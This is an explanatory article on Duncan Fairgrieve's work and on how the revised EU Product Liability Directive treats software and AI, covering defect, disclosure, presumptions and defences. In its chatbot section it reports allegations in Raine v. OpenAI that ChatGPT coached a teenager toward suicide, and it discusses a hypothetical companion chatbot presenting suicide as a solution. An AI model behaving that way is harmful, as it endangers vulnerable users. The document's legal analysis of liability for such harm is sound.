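# Duncan Fairgrieve on the revised EU Product Liability Directive and AI

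## Who is Duncan Fairgrieve, and what part did Fairgrieve play in the EU's review of product liability?

Duncan Fairgrieve is a comparative lawyer who works in London and Paris. One of his main subjects is product liability, the law on who pays when a faulty product injures someone or damages their belongings. The European Union's first law on the subject, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), made producers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody had been careless. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the Revised Directive), governs products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Doubts about how the old rules applied to software and artificial intelligence were a major reason for the change. Fairgrieve joined a European Commission expert group on the 1985 Directive in 2018, and he directs a forum where lawyers, companies and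 officials have discussed the reform. He has published a great deal on product liability but has made few direct statements about AI.

### Strict liability and the 1985 Directive

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability for harm requires no such proof. Popat, Mallet and Foster (2024), in *New EU Directive on Liability for Defective Products 2024/2853*, give the example of a faulty electric heater that starts a fire at home. The injured consumer can claim damages without proving what caused the fault. In negligence, the same consumer would have to show what the manufacturer should have done differently. The European Commission noted in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied its proposal for the Revised Directive, that such proof became very hard to find as production grew more complex during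 the twentieth century.

Under the 1985 Directive, the claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage means death, personal injury, or harm to consumer property above a threshold of €500. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court judges this in light of all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, how it could reasonably be expected to be used, and when it went into circulation. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers. The defendant is usually the manufacturer, but may also be a component maker, an importer or a firm that put its own trade mark on the goods.

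Once the claimant has proved all this, the producer is liable unless it can prove a defence. It may show that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It may also plead the development risks defence by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The claimant must start proceedings within three years of identifying the damage, the defect and the producer, and within ten years of the day the product went into circulation.

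So strict liability does not make compensation automatic. It moves the dispute from the producer's conduct to the product, and that dispute can still be hard to win when the product is complex. The European Commission found in a 2018 evaluation that claimants struggled with the burden of proof in such cases. People whose case falls outside the 1985 Directive, for instance because a service rather than a product hurt them, normally have to prove fault under national law.

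According to Wagner (2024), the 1985 Directive was the first EU legislation on non-contractual liability and took more than a decade to prepare, with discussions inside the Commission going back to the late 1960s. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets out what national law must achieve and leaves each state to write the rules into its own legislation. Comparative lawyers therefore have much to study in how different legal systems implemented the 1985 Directive. The United Kingdom, then a member state, did so through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still governs strict product liability there. When the European Commission prepared the new law, it considered switching to a regulation but dropped the idea because product liability rules are closely tied to national civil codes and no stakeholder had asked for the switch.

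### A career between London and Paris

Fairgrieve studied at King's College London, Oxford and the Sorbonne. According to 1COR, his barristers' chambers, he has been a senior fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), a London research institute, since 2001. He is also Professor of Comparative Law at Paris-Dauphine University. He joined the Paris bar in 2002 and practises both there as an *avocat* and as an English barrister. In January 2022 he became an honorary Queen's Counsel (now King's Counsel).

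Much of Fairgrieve's court work does not involve products. His chambers, 1COR, lists first his Supreme Court appeals about whether police forces and other public authorities owe damages for negligence. In one of them, *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), he appeared for the successful claimant. 1COR also credits him with a part in many of the landmark product cases in England and France, over medicines, medical devices, chemicals, cars, yachts and tobacco.

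His main work on the subject is *Product Liability* (Fairgrieve and Goldberg, 2020), a practitioners' textbook from Oxford University Press, now in its third edition. It compares English law with case law from the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France and Germany. Most of the litigation concerns drugs and medical devices, though recent English claims have also involved a child's buggy, an all-terrain vehicle and a coffee cup. European Commission officials used the book when they prepared the Revised Directive. They cited it, along with a study by the Austrian-based law professor Christiane Wendehorst and an interview with a lawyers' organisation, to support the point that a medically diagnosed psychological condition generally counts as personal injury, while mere stress or anxiety does not. This was a small contribution, and it concerned the kinds of harm a claimant can recover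 for, not whether software is a product.

### Writing on reform before AI took over the debate

The Commission has reviewed the 1985 Directive at intervals, and Fairgrieve has been commenting on the reviews for almost twenty years. The debate on reform began in earnest with a Commission Green Paper of 1999, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*. After that third report came out in 2006, Fairgrieve and Geraint Howells, a British specialist in consumer law, responded in the *Modern Law Review* with *Rethinking Product Liability* (Howells and Fairgrieve, 2007). Its full title refers to "a missing element" in the Commission's review but does not identify the element, and Lancaster University's repository lists the article without an abstract or text. *Is product liability still a global problem?* (Fairgrieve and Howells, 2007) briefly surveyed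 nearly two decades of developments in the field, inside and outside Europe.

*The Product Liability Directive: Time to get Soft?* (2013) is usually cited under the names of Fairgrieve, Howells and the barrister Marcus Pilgerstorfer. They saw ample evidence of uncertainty about some key provisions and no sign that the Commission was keen to revise them. They asked how reform could be achieved, leaving aside what the rules ought to be. Some changes, such as abolishing the ten-year limit, might need legislation. For the rest, they considered "soft law", meaning guidance that does not bind the courts. They concluded that guidance might help, but that the EU should first make a minor amendment to the 1985 Directive to authorise it.

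Courts were slow to clear up the uncertainty. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation counted only about 50 to 60 product liability cases a year across the EU. The Commission later called that count incomplete and estimated between 209 and 452, with perhaps six or seven times as many disputes settled out of court without setting a precedent.

The European Commission (2018) reported that the 1985 Directive "continues to be an adequate tool", although products had become much more complex. It also took up the idea of guidance, promising a comprehensive document on the burden of proof and the meaning of terms such as product, producer, defect and damage. Early the next year, Fairgrieve (2019) published *Reforming the European Product Liability Directive: Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose?* (the more things change, the more they stay the same) in the *Journal of Personal Injury Law*.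 HAL, the French open archive, holds only the reference, and the subtitle is poor evidence of what Fairgrieve concluded because it is phrased as a question. Fairgrieve and Eleonora Rajneri also published an article on software in 2019.

### The expert group and its unfinished guidance

The Commission set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018. It had two halves, which the Commission called formations. The product liability half was to advise on how the 1985 Directive applied to traditional products and new technologies, and to help draw up the guidance. The new technologies half was to assess liability law as a whole and recommend changes to it, at EU or national level.

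According to BIICL's biography, *Professor Duncan Fairgrieve*, he was appointed in 2018 to the Commission's "Expert Group on Product Liability" to review how the 1985 Directive worked and draft guidance on it. Those tasks belonged to the product liability half of the group. The evidence for his appointment is BIICL's page, as the Commission's later account of the group's discussions does not name individual members.

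The group's best-known publication, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), came from the new technologies half, whose members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Among other things, they recommended strict liability for those who operate AI-driven robots in public spaces, advised on producers' defences, and saw no need to give autonomous systems legal personality. Fairgrieve is not among the fifteen members listed in CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2019), though Wendehorst is. The product liability half did send two observers, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Fairgrieve's appointment alone is therefore not grounds for attributing any of the report's recommendations on AI to him.

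The product liability half left much less material. Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, by a lawyer who attended the first meeting on 8 June 2018, says it brought together private experts and representatives of national governments and organisations. Their discussion went well beyond AI. They considered whether the person who printed a 3D-printed object, the maker of the printer or the supplier of the design should be liable for it, and whether a court should weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects when deciding if the drug is defective. They also discussed easier rules of proof for consumers and a time limit of twenty years instead of ten for products such as medicines. The lawyer objected that changing the burden of proof or the time limit would need new legislation, not just guidance. The 2013 article had made a similar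 point about the ten-year limit.

Over the following year this half of the group met four times, according to JD Supra's *European Product Liability Directive*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Commission wrote the drafts and amended them in response to the experts' comments, so BIICL's phrase about responsibility for "drafting guidance" probably overstates the members' role. The process produced a preliminary version of the guidance, arranged by concept (product, producer, defect and so on), and a summary of issues on which the experts could not agree. Hogan Lovells expected the final guidance by the middle of 2019.

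The European Commission explained in 2022 that the experts had interpreted the 1985 Directive in conflicting ways, that "no consensus could be reached" and that the guidance "was not completed". Software was one of the main obstacles. Some members argued that the Directive covered only software physically embedded in a product when it first went into circulation, which would exclude every later update. Others argued that it already covered software supplied separately. They also disagreed on whether a software developer counted as a producer, and on how far courts could use presumptions to ease the claimant's burden of proof. The Commission does not attribute these positions to named experts, so it is unclear which ones Fairgrieve held.

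A text that everyone could accept would have been limited in scope. According to the European Commission, it could have confirmed that manufacturers are liable for software they build into a product before sale, and that a security flaw present from the start can be a defect. It could not have covered developers of software sold on its own, or vulnerabilities that emerge later.

The Commission went ahead without the small amendment that the 2013 article had proposed as a foundation for guidance. An amendment would have given the guidance more authority, but it is hard to see how it would have settled a dispute over whether software was covered at all. Guidance also became a political position, which it had not been in the article. In the public consultation before the Revised Directive, 65 per cent of businesses and business associations opposed changing the law, and several asked for guidance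 instead. The 2013 article was about method and expressly did not prescribe solutions, so it would be a mistake to read it as support for the businesses' position. The expert group had closed by March 2022, as Rosén Fondahn (2022) mentioned in *DOIs Members of Expert Group on liability and new technologies*, a request to the Commission for members' declarations of interests. The Commission proposed new legislation that September.

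### The Product Liability Forum

Fairgrieve also has a longer-lasting connection with the reform, as director of the Product Liability Forum. The Forum, which began in 2004, is a BIICL membership group of lawyers, academics, companies, regulators and consumer representatives. In *Product Liability Forum*, BIICL describes it as independent and academic, not a lobby group or tied to any particular perspective or sector.

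The forum's meetings kept pace with the EU's timetable. On 30 January 2019, less than three weeks before a session of the expert group, speakers discussed whether the 1985 Directive was fit for purpose given new technology. A seminar in May 2021 covered American decisions that hold online marketplaces strictly liable for what third parties sell on them. According to BIICL's list of events, Mark Beamish, a legal and policy officer at the Commission, updated members on the reform on 10 March 2022, about six months before the Commission published its proposal. An online meeting in October 2024 marked the signing of the Revised Directive. The forum has also met on reform of UK law.

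Beamish came back at least twice. BIICL's *Reviewing the new Product Liability Directive* lists four speakers for a closed meeting on the final text in July 2024: Beamish, Howells, Pierre Chalançon of the appliance maker Vorwerk and Pablo Rojas Abad of MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's association. They were to cover what counts as a product, defectiveness, the burden of proof and the wider range of injuries. Beamish then led a meeting in Brussels on 19 November 2025, for which BIICL's *Assessing the new Product Liability Directive* (2025) introduces him as "drafter of the new PLD". The eight panellists included lawyers from firms in five cities, Rojas Abad again, and one representative each from the American Chamber of Commerce and the French patients' organisation France Assos Santé.

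Fairgrieve could evidently bring together the official who drafted the law and the people who would have to work with it, and did so for years. The person who convenes a debate need not share the speakers' opinions, so the guest lists, which have more speakers from industry than from patients' or consumers' groups, are not good evidence of his own views. If an advocate's clients counted as evidence of the advocate's views, a case like *Robinson* would suggest that he leans away from industry. BIICL's notice for the July 2024 event mentions Fairgrieve only as the person to email for a place, and neither that notice nor the one for Brussels quotes him on the merits of the Revised Directive.

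## Are software and AI products, and when is an AI system defective?

The 1985 Directive covered "all movables", and more than thirty years later lawyers still disagreed about whether that included software. Fairgrieve and Rajneri (2019), in *Is Software a Product under the Product Liability Directive?*, called this "clearly an unacceptable position" given the importance of new technology in the economy. They saw the Commission's review, and the guidance it was then drafting, as a chance to settle the question, which would better protect consumers and give industry more legal certainty. They probably wanted software covered, since a clear exclusion would have given industry certainty without helping consumers, but their abstract does not quite say so.

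### What the old wording left open

Linklaters' *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive* compares the views of member states and scholars on whether the 1985 Directive covered software. It describes a consensus that the Directive applied to programs on a data carrier or installed on a mechanical control unit. They disagreed mainly about standalone programs, and much of the argument was about electricity, which the Directive named as a product although some member states regard it as intangible. Some commentators treated this as a one-off exception, reasoning that legislators would have listed other intangible things if they had wanted to cover them. Others took it as evidence that a product need not have a physical form.

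Translation made agreement harder. The English word "movable" can include intangible things, whereas the German version uses *bewegliche Sache*, and a *Sache* in the German Civil Code is a physical object. Austria adopted the narrower meaning in its statute, which defines a product as movable tangible property, including energy. Even so, Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues reported in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product* (2021) that it was debatable how far the Austrian law covered digital content.

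The Court of Justice of the EU did not directly decide whether software is a product. In *Krone* (2021) it refused to apply product liability to harmful advice printed in a newspaper. Three months later, in *Software Incubator*, it accepted that downloaded software could count as goods under a separate law on commercial agents. Bexis, an American blogger on product liability, called the court's conclusions on computerised information arguably conflicting. The Commission had not finished its guidance, so the question was left to the legislators.

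### Software, AI and updates under the Revised Directive

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Revised Directive, still defines a product as any movable, but the definition now expressly includes software, alongside electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. Digital manufacturing files control a machine as it makes a physical object. If someone commercially supplies a faulty design file and the 3D-printed object hurts a person, the supplier of the file can be liable, which resolves a question the expert group had debated in 2018.

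Most of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals guide a court's interpretation but do not bind it. Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Software counts as a product whether it is stored on the user's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. Developers, whose status had divided the expert group, count as manufacturers, and so do "providers" of AI systems as defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI.

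Updates count as components of the product. A manufacturer is responsible for them if it supplies them itself or consents to another firm supplying them. The Revised Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. Merely recommending another company's software, or making it technically possible to connect it, does not amount to consent.

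Free and open-source software falls outside the law if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source code into a robot and sells the robot, the company is strictly liable for a defect in the code and the volunteer is not. The exemption ends when a supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. The law also covers free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services could find it hard to rely on the exemption, though the recitals do not discuss that case.

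### Information, and the example of a navigation system

The recitals exclude information as such, so the contents of an e-book or a media file are not a product, and neither is "mere source code". CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, credited this exclusion to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, and urged the legislators to keep it.

In a car's navigation system, the program that calculates the route is software and therefore a product, but map data is harder to classify. In 2022 Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, argued that product liability should not cover the regular supply of data such as maps for GPS, partly because people can usually claim under their contract with the supplier. The legislators, however, extended the law to a "related service", meaning a digital service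 without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Such a service is a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it. The recital gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example but does not mention maps. An online map that the manufacturer keeps up to date would seem to fit the definition, while a map file that the driver buys separately looks more like an e-book.

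The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by seven law professors including Koch and Wendehorst, draws a further distinction between information that a system merely displays and information that it generates. Their example is a home remedy for a skin complaint, posted on a social media platform, in which a typing error turns eight minutes of horseradish poultice into eight hours. If the platform only shows the post, it should have the same protection as the publisher of a book. If its AI system writes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the system's manufacturer. The professors would also attribute the error to the system if it had several versions of the recipe to choose from and showed only the wrong one because its training had led it to favour long treatments.

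On that approach, a navigation system that copies a wrong road name from its map is displaying information, while one that misreads a correct map and sends the driver the wrong way down a motorway has a software fault. The exclusion would rarely apply to chatbots, since they generate nearly everything they output. But a chatbot's wrong answer is still information in the ordinary sense, and the court may not accept the Institute's distinction.

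### Is strict liability for software justified?

Bauer and Sisto objected to this approach in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a 2023 paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. They argued that standalone software "cannot physically act upon any person or property", that bugs are a normal part of software and developers can fix them quickly and remotely, and that developers often have no control over what other firms do with their code. They therefore considered strict liability disproportionate and existing contract and fault-based rules a better fit.

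BSA, a software industry association, pointed to an inconsistency in the Commission's position. The Commission had long maintained in trade negotiations that standalone software was not a product under the world trade rules on goods, and that supplying it electronically was a service. The inconsistency is awkward for the Commission, but how software is classified in trade negotiations need not determine who compensates an injured person.

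Koch and colleagues argued for including software as a product largely on grounds of consistency. People buy apps separately from any device, and a faulty app can lead to injury or property damage. They thought it would be odd to treat a program as a component when it comes inside a machine but ignore it when it is supplied on its own. They argued similarly that a developer of cloud software does much the same job as one who sells a program and updates it regularly, and that users expect the same safety from both.

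Bauer and Sisto are right that software injures people only through something else, such as a machine or a person who relies on the output, but the harm is still real. One of the European Law Institute's examples is an app that wrongly tells a woman with skin cancer that she has nothing to worry about. The cancer does the physical damage, but the app is the reason she does not see a doctor. Bauer and Sisto would accept strict liability for critical applications that can cause serious harm, so the disagreement is about how much other software it should cover.

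Their argument about cost is stronger. The Commission estimated that liability insurance premiums would rise by 25 per cent on average, though that figure also reflects the wider range of compensable damage and the easier rules of proof. Bauer and Sisto doubted that insurers could reliably price cover for general-purpose software, such as chatbots, because nobody can list its uses in advance. They also expected the reform to create legal uncertainty, which Fairgrieve and Rajneri had hoped it would reduce. The new text is clearer than the old one on whether software is a product, but the boundary between software and services is now uncertain.

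### Chatbots and social media

Under the Revised Directive, software that people use as an online service is a product, but "services as such" are not, and the legislators did not explain how to tell them apart. The distinction matters because claims are already before the American courts. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. The European Law Institute expects similar cases in Europe and considers whether the Revised Directive would apply to them.

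The Institute tentatively suggests that whether software is a product or a service depends on who is using it. Someone who drives their own car is using a product, while someone who takes a taxi is buying a service from a company that uses the car. With software, a court would consider who chose the tool, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who is the first to check the output. A person who opens a companion chatbot, types to it and reads its replies does all of these things. The Institute concludes that such a chatbot is clearly a product, including one that presents suicide as a solution to the user's problems. A lonely person in a crisis still counts as the user, even though they may be badly placed to check the chatbot's advice, because the criterion concerns who has the role of checking, regardless of how well they perform it.

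Social media is harder to bring within the law. Users decide when to open the app, but the platform decides how to rank and filter the posts, so a court might well regard the feed as a service. The European Law Institute suggests two arguments for liability. The first relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which the Court of Justice applied the 1985 Directive to a defective fluid that one public hospital had made for treatment at another. By analogy, a platform that writes its own moderation software could be liable as the manufacturer of that software, even if it offers the public a service. The second treats the app as the product and the feed as a related service. The Institute admits that the court might reject the first argument and find the second far-fetched. At least until the court rules, a claim over a chatbot is therefore much easier to bring within the law than one over a social media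 feed.

### How a court judges defect in an AI system

Article 7 of the Revised Directive keeps the 1985 test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the victim, but also consider the specific needs of the intended users. The European Law Institute notes that considering those needs could raise the standard for software meant for children.

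Several of the circumstances that a court must consider are there with digital products in mind:

- **Learning after release.** A court takes account of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If continuous learning changes the system substantially, the law treats the changed system as newly supplied on the date of the change.
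- **Cybersecurity.** A vulnerability can make a product defective, for example if the product does not meet security requirements that matter for safety.
- **Other safety rules and recalls.** Both are relevant to what people may expect, but a recall does not in itself create a presumption that the product is defective.
- **Timing.** If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the relevant moment is when that control ends.

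A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning of everything that might go wrong, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes would not be a complete answer to a claim. But releasing a better version of a product does not by itself make the earlier one defective, which matters to companies that replace their AI models every few months.

Claimants do not have to find the faulty line of code. The European Law Institute reads Article 7 as allowing a court to look at how the software operates and ask whether the public may reasonably expect it not to pose the danger in question. This is useful when a system's inner workings are hard to explain. The Institute cautions that software errors are common and largely unavoidable, so a program that caused harm was not necessarily defective. National courts will have to decide, for example, whether people may expect a skin cancer app never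 to miss a tumour.

Santos Silva and colleagues, including Fairgrieve, studied how courts in thirteen European legal systems judge defect, and worried about a standard based on what people actually expect. They thought the public might want digital technology to be completely safe, and gave the reaction to accidents involving autonomous vehicles as an example. Such accidents are rare for the distance travelled, they wrote, but people take them as proof that the vehicles are not safe enough. They argued that liability on that basis would be "excessive" and would slow technological development or, more likely, leave EU consumers with worse access to modern products. They offered no data on the gap between expectation and reality, and said they knew of no research on it.

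If the standard is objective, as the authors thought most lawyers accepted, courts need a way to decide which expectations are justified. The authors considered having courts weigh a product's overall benefits against its overall risks. Most of them saw no conflict between this and the 1985 Directive, though a footnote cites contrary work by one of them, Rajneri. On this approach, people might have to tolerate an unavoidable risk in a medicine but could reasonably expect complete safety from something made purely for entertainment. The same reasoning would presumably allow more risk in a diagnostic AI system than in a companion chatbot, but the authors did not discuss either.

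The article has eleven authors, so it is weaker evidence of Fairgrieve's own opinion than a solo work would be. It confirms that he and nine of his co-authors belonged to the product liability half of the Commission's expert group, and it states that the views are the authors' own. It also records that the group discussed whether unforeseen behaviour by an autonomous system could be a defect, and Recital 32 now strongly suggests that it can.

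### *Boston Scientific* and copies of the same model

The expert group also asked how far a ruling on medical devices could extend to other products. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the manufacturer had found a fault in some of its pacemakers, and the dispute also concerned implantable defibrillators. The Court of Justice held that if devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that a particular patient's device is faulty. As Courthouse News reported, the Court reasoned that the patients' vulnerability justified a higher standard of safety. It also held that the manufacturer could be liable for the cost of replacing the devices.

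In *European product liability after Boston Scientific* (2017), Fairgrieve and Marcus Pilgerstorfer assessed the Boston Scientific judgment. They examined the court's idea of a defect as an "abnormal potential for damage", its use of the principle of "full and proper" compensation to allow recovery of the cost of removing a device, and its approach to causation. It is not clear from the abstract whether they agreed with the court.

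Lawyers disagreed from the start about how broadly the ruling applied. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) thought it covered only life-sustaining devices with an elevated risk of failure, but wondered whether national courts would apply it more widely. Some claimants tried to extend it to hip prostheses. According to Kennedys' *German Federal Court decision on interpretation of a defect*, an English court in *Wilkes* instead preferred to weigh all the circumstances of the case, and the German decision further eroded the ruling. The Revised Directive keeps the idea in recital 30, again for especially risky products such as life-sustaining devices. Its wording is arguably narrower, since it refers to a series in which a product has "already proven to be defective", whereas the court had accepted a potential defect.

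Neither the ruling nor the recital mentions software, so any application to AI is an inference. The pacemaker patients could not tell whether their own device had the fault, but a flaw in one copy of an AI model is present in every unmodified copy of that version, so a claimant might not need *Boston Scientific* to show it. It would be harder to show that the flaw affected the answer a particular user received. The comparison also becomes less reliable once customers retrain their copies or the copies go on learning, and people do not expect most chatbots to be as safe as a pacemaker.

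### Products that behave

Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University thinks the difficulty with AI lies in the usual tests of defect themselves, not only in the list of circumstances a court considers. In *New Defects: Liability for Product Behavior*, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), she argues that these tests suit things in a fixed condition, while products with AI components exhibit behaviour. The law of fault can hold people and companies to a standard of behaviour, but not products. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects" and a uniform approach to deciding which digital technologies are products, noting that American courts have classified the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another.

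The EU has largely settled by legislation whether software and AI are products. It has also partly addressed her point about behaviour, by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to learn and by holding manufacturers to the expectation that they design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. But it has not said how well an AI system must behave. A court could compare the system with a careful human, a rival system or an acceptable error rate, and Article 7 does not specify which. A test based on risk management might fill that gap, but if it meant examining the manufacturer's precautions, it would bring back much of the inquiry into carelessness that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

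## What must a person harmed by AI prove, and can the maker plead that the defect could not have been discovered?

An injured person normally has to show that the AI system fell below whatever standard the court expects of it, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Suppose a person with diabetes uses an app that takes readings from a glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses. A few weeks after the manufacturer sends out an update, the app recommends three times the dose the patient needs. The patient injects it, their blood sugar falls dangerously low, and they collapse and break a hip. The manufacturer says the sensor may have been faulty or the patient may have entered the wrong details for their dinner.

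The Revised Directive governs the claim if the app came onto the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. An older app would normally stay under the 1985 Directive, at least until an update changed it so substantially that the law treated it as a new product.

### Getting the evidence

Article 10 keeps the old starting point that the patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Hospital records should prove the damage. The defect is harder to prove because the patient sees only the recommended dose, not how the app arrived at it.

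Strict liability also helps claimants less than its name suggests. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (2023), Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a Paris law professor and former member of the Commission's expert group, distinguished manufacturing defects from design defects. A claimant can prove a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its intended design. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that the product should have been designed differently, which comes close to proving fault. The insulin app could have either kind of defect. If a programmer's mistake made the update depart from the manufacturer's dosing formula, comparing the update with the formula would reveal the defect. If the app relies on a machine-learning model that works as built but misjudges certain patients, the dispute is about what a better design would have done.

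In both cases the patient needs the manufacturer's records. Under Article 9, a claimant who has started proceedings can ask the court to order disclosure if they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The dose history on the phone and the hospital's blood sugar readings would probably be enough. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, which might include test results for the update, a record of code changes and complaints from other users. According to the directive's recitals, it may also have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it holds. The court can require it to present the evidence in an easily understood form if the cost and effort are proportionate, which would help a patient who has no expert to interpret raw logs.

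Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so the patient cannot demand everything the manufacturer has written about the app. To protect trade secrets, the court can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing. The manufacturer can also request evidence, such as the patient's record of meals, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

The new right does not cover evidence held by third parties, such as a cloud company that is not being sued, and it applies only once a court case has begun. National law decides whether the patient can see any evidence earlier. In a country that doesn't allow this, the patient must bear the cost of suing before finding out how strong the claim is.

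### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10 then sets out five situations in which the court must presume part of the case.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds the test results for the update |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The app does not keep the logs that a safety rule requires |
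| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | The app recommends a dose that no patient could need |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Blood sugar collapses after an excessive dose |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain the model's output, but doses jumped after the update |

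The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the sensor sent a false reading and that the app would have recommended the right dose for the patient's real blood sugar. The patient must still prove the damage, which no presumption covers.

"Obvious malfunction" is a narrow category, and the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose three times too high for one patient may be normal for another, so a court might well need a doctor's evidence to see the problem. The malfunction would then hardly be obvious. The presumption of a causal link applies once the patient has "established" a defect. The text does not expressly cover a presumed defect, but one is probably enough, because a court treats a presumed fact as proved unless it is rebutted.

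The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning among the relevant kinds of complexity, along with cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove it or explain which features of the model cause the difficulty. They then need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This helps claimants significantly where national courts would otherwise demand a high degree of probability, as they often do. Evidence that the app's advice was sensible before the update and erratic afterwards, and that other users had the same trouble, might be enough without explaining what went wrong inside the model.

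In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a rule more favourable to victims. Once a victim proved that a digital technology had caused the harm, the producer would have to disprove the defect if proving it would be disproportionately difficult or costly. Under that rule the patient would not have had to show that a defect was likely. The legislators deliberately avoided fully reversing the burden of proof, and the recitals describe their version as a fair apportionment of risk. How much this compromise helps victims will depend on what national courts accept as "likely" and "excessively difficult", since the Revised Directive defines neither term.

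### "The app was safe when we released it"

Suppose the patient has proved the defect and the causal link. The app was safe when the patient downloaded it, and an update introduced the fault. Under Article 7 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the manufacturer would have had a good defence, because it could plead that the defect probably arose after release.

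The European Union kept this defence in Article 11 but removed it for defects that come from software, updates, related digital services or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. The insulin app's manufacturer supplied the update itself, so it cannot use the defence.

The exception also covers missing updates. If the manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault and sends no correction, it cannot argue that the app was safe on the day of release. According to the recitals, the Revised Directive creates no duty to provide updates, so a regulator could not use it to order one, but a manufacturer that leaves a product unsafe may have to pay for the consequences. If the manufacturer did send a correction and the patient carelessly ignored it, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. If a hacker exploited a security defect in the app and altered the dose, the hacker's actions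 do not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes.

Two other arguments are unlikely to help the manufacturer. It could say that the app complied with the law, but it would have to prove that compliance caused the defect, and a regulator's approval does not show that. It could also point to terms and conditions in which the patient accepted all risks, but Article 15 prevents it from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract.

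### "Nobody could have discovered the defect"

The manufacturer's best remaining argument is the development risks defence. Under the 1985 version, producers could escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time they put the product into circulation did not allow the defect to be discovered. According to Borghetti, the defence was the most contested point in the negotiations. Some governments feared that strict liability would overburden industry, and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain insisted on the defence. The compromise included it but let each member state exclude it. The 1985 text also called for the Council to review the defence after ten years and decide whether to repeal it, but the defence survived.

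The test for whether a defect could have been discovered is objective. According to recital 52 of the Revised Directive, a court looks to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", not to what the particular manufacturer knew. A small developer cannot invoke the defence by showing that it never read the relevant research. The defence also would not cover an ordinary programming error that known testing methods could have found.

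The revised Directive changes the period over which a court assesses knowledge. Suppose the update went out in March, a study published in May showed that models of this type overestimate doses for people with kidney disease, and the patient, who has kidney disease, collapsed in July. If only the knowledge available in March counted, the defence might succeed. But the manufacturer could still send updates in May, so it still controlled the app when the flaw became discoverable, and the defence ought to fail.

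Article 11 leaves some room for argument because it refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control. A manufacturer might contend that it need only show the defect was undiscoverable on the release date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading. That reading also makes more sense because the legislators had just removed the later-defect defence for the same kind of product.

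AI makes it harder to decide what must be undiscoverable for the development risks defence to apply. The manufacturer will say that nobody could have foreseen this particular wrong dose, while the patient will say that everyone knew such models sometimes behave unexpectedly. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies took the patient's view and recommended that the defence should not apply to emerging digital technologies. It reasoned that a producer should not escape liability if it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur.

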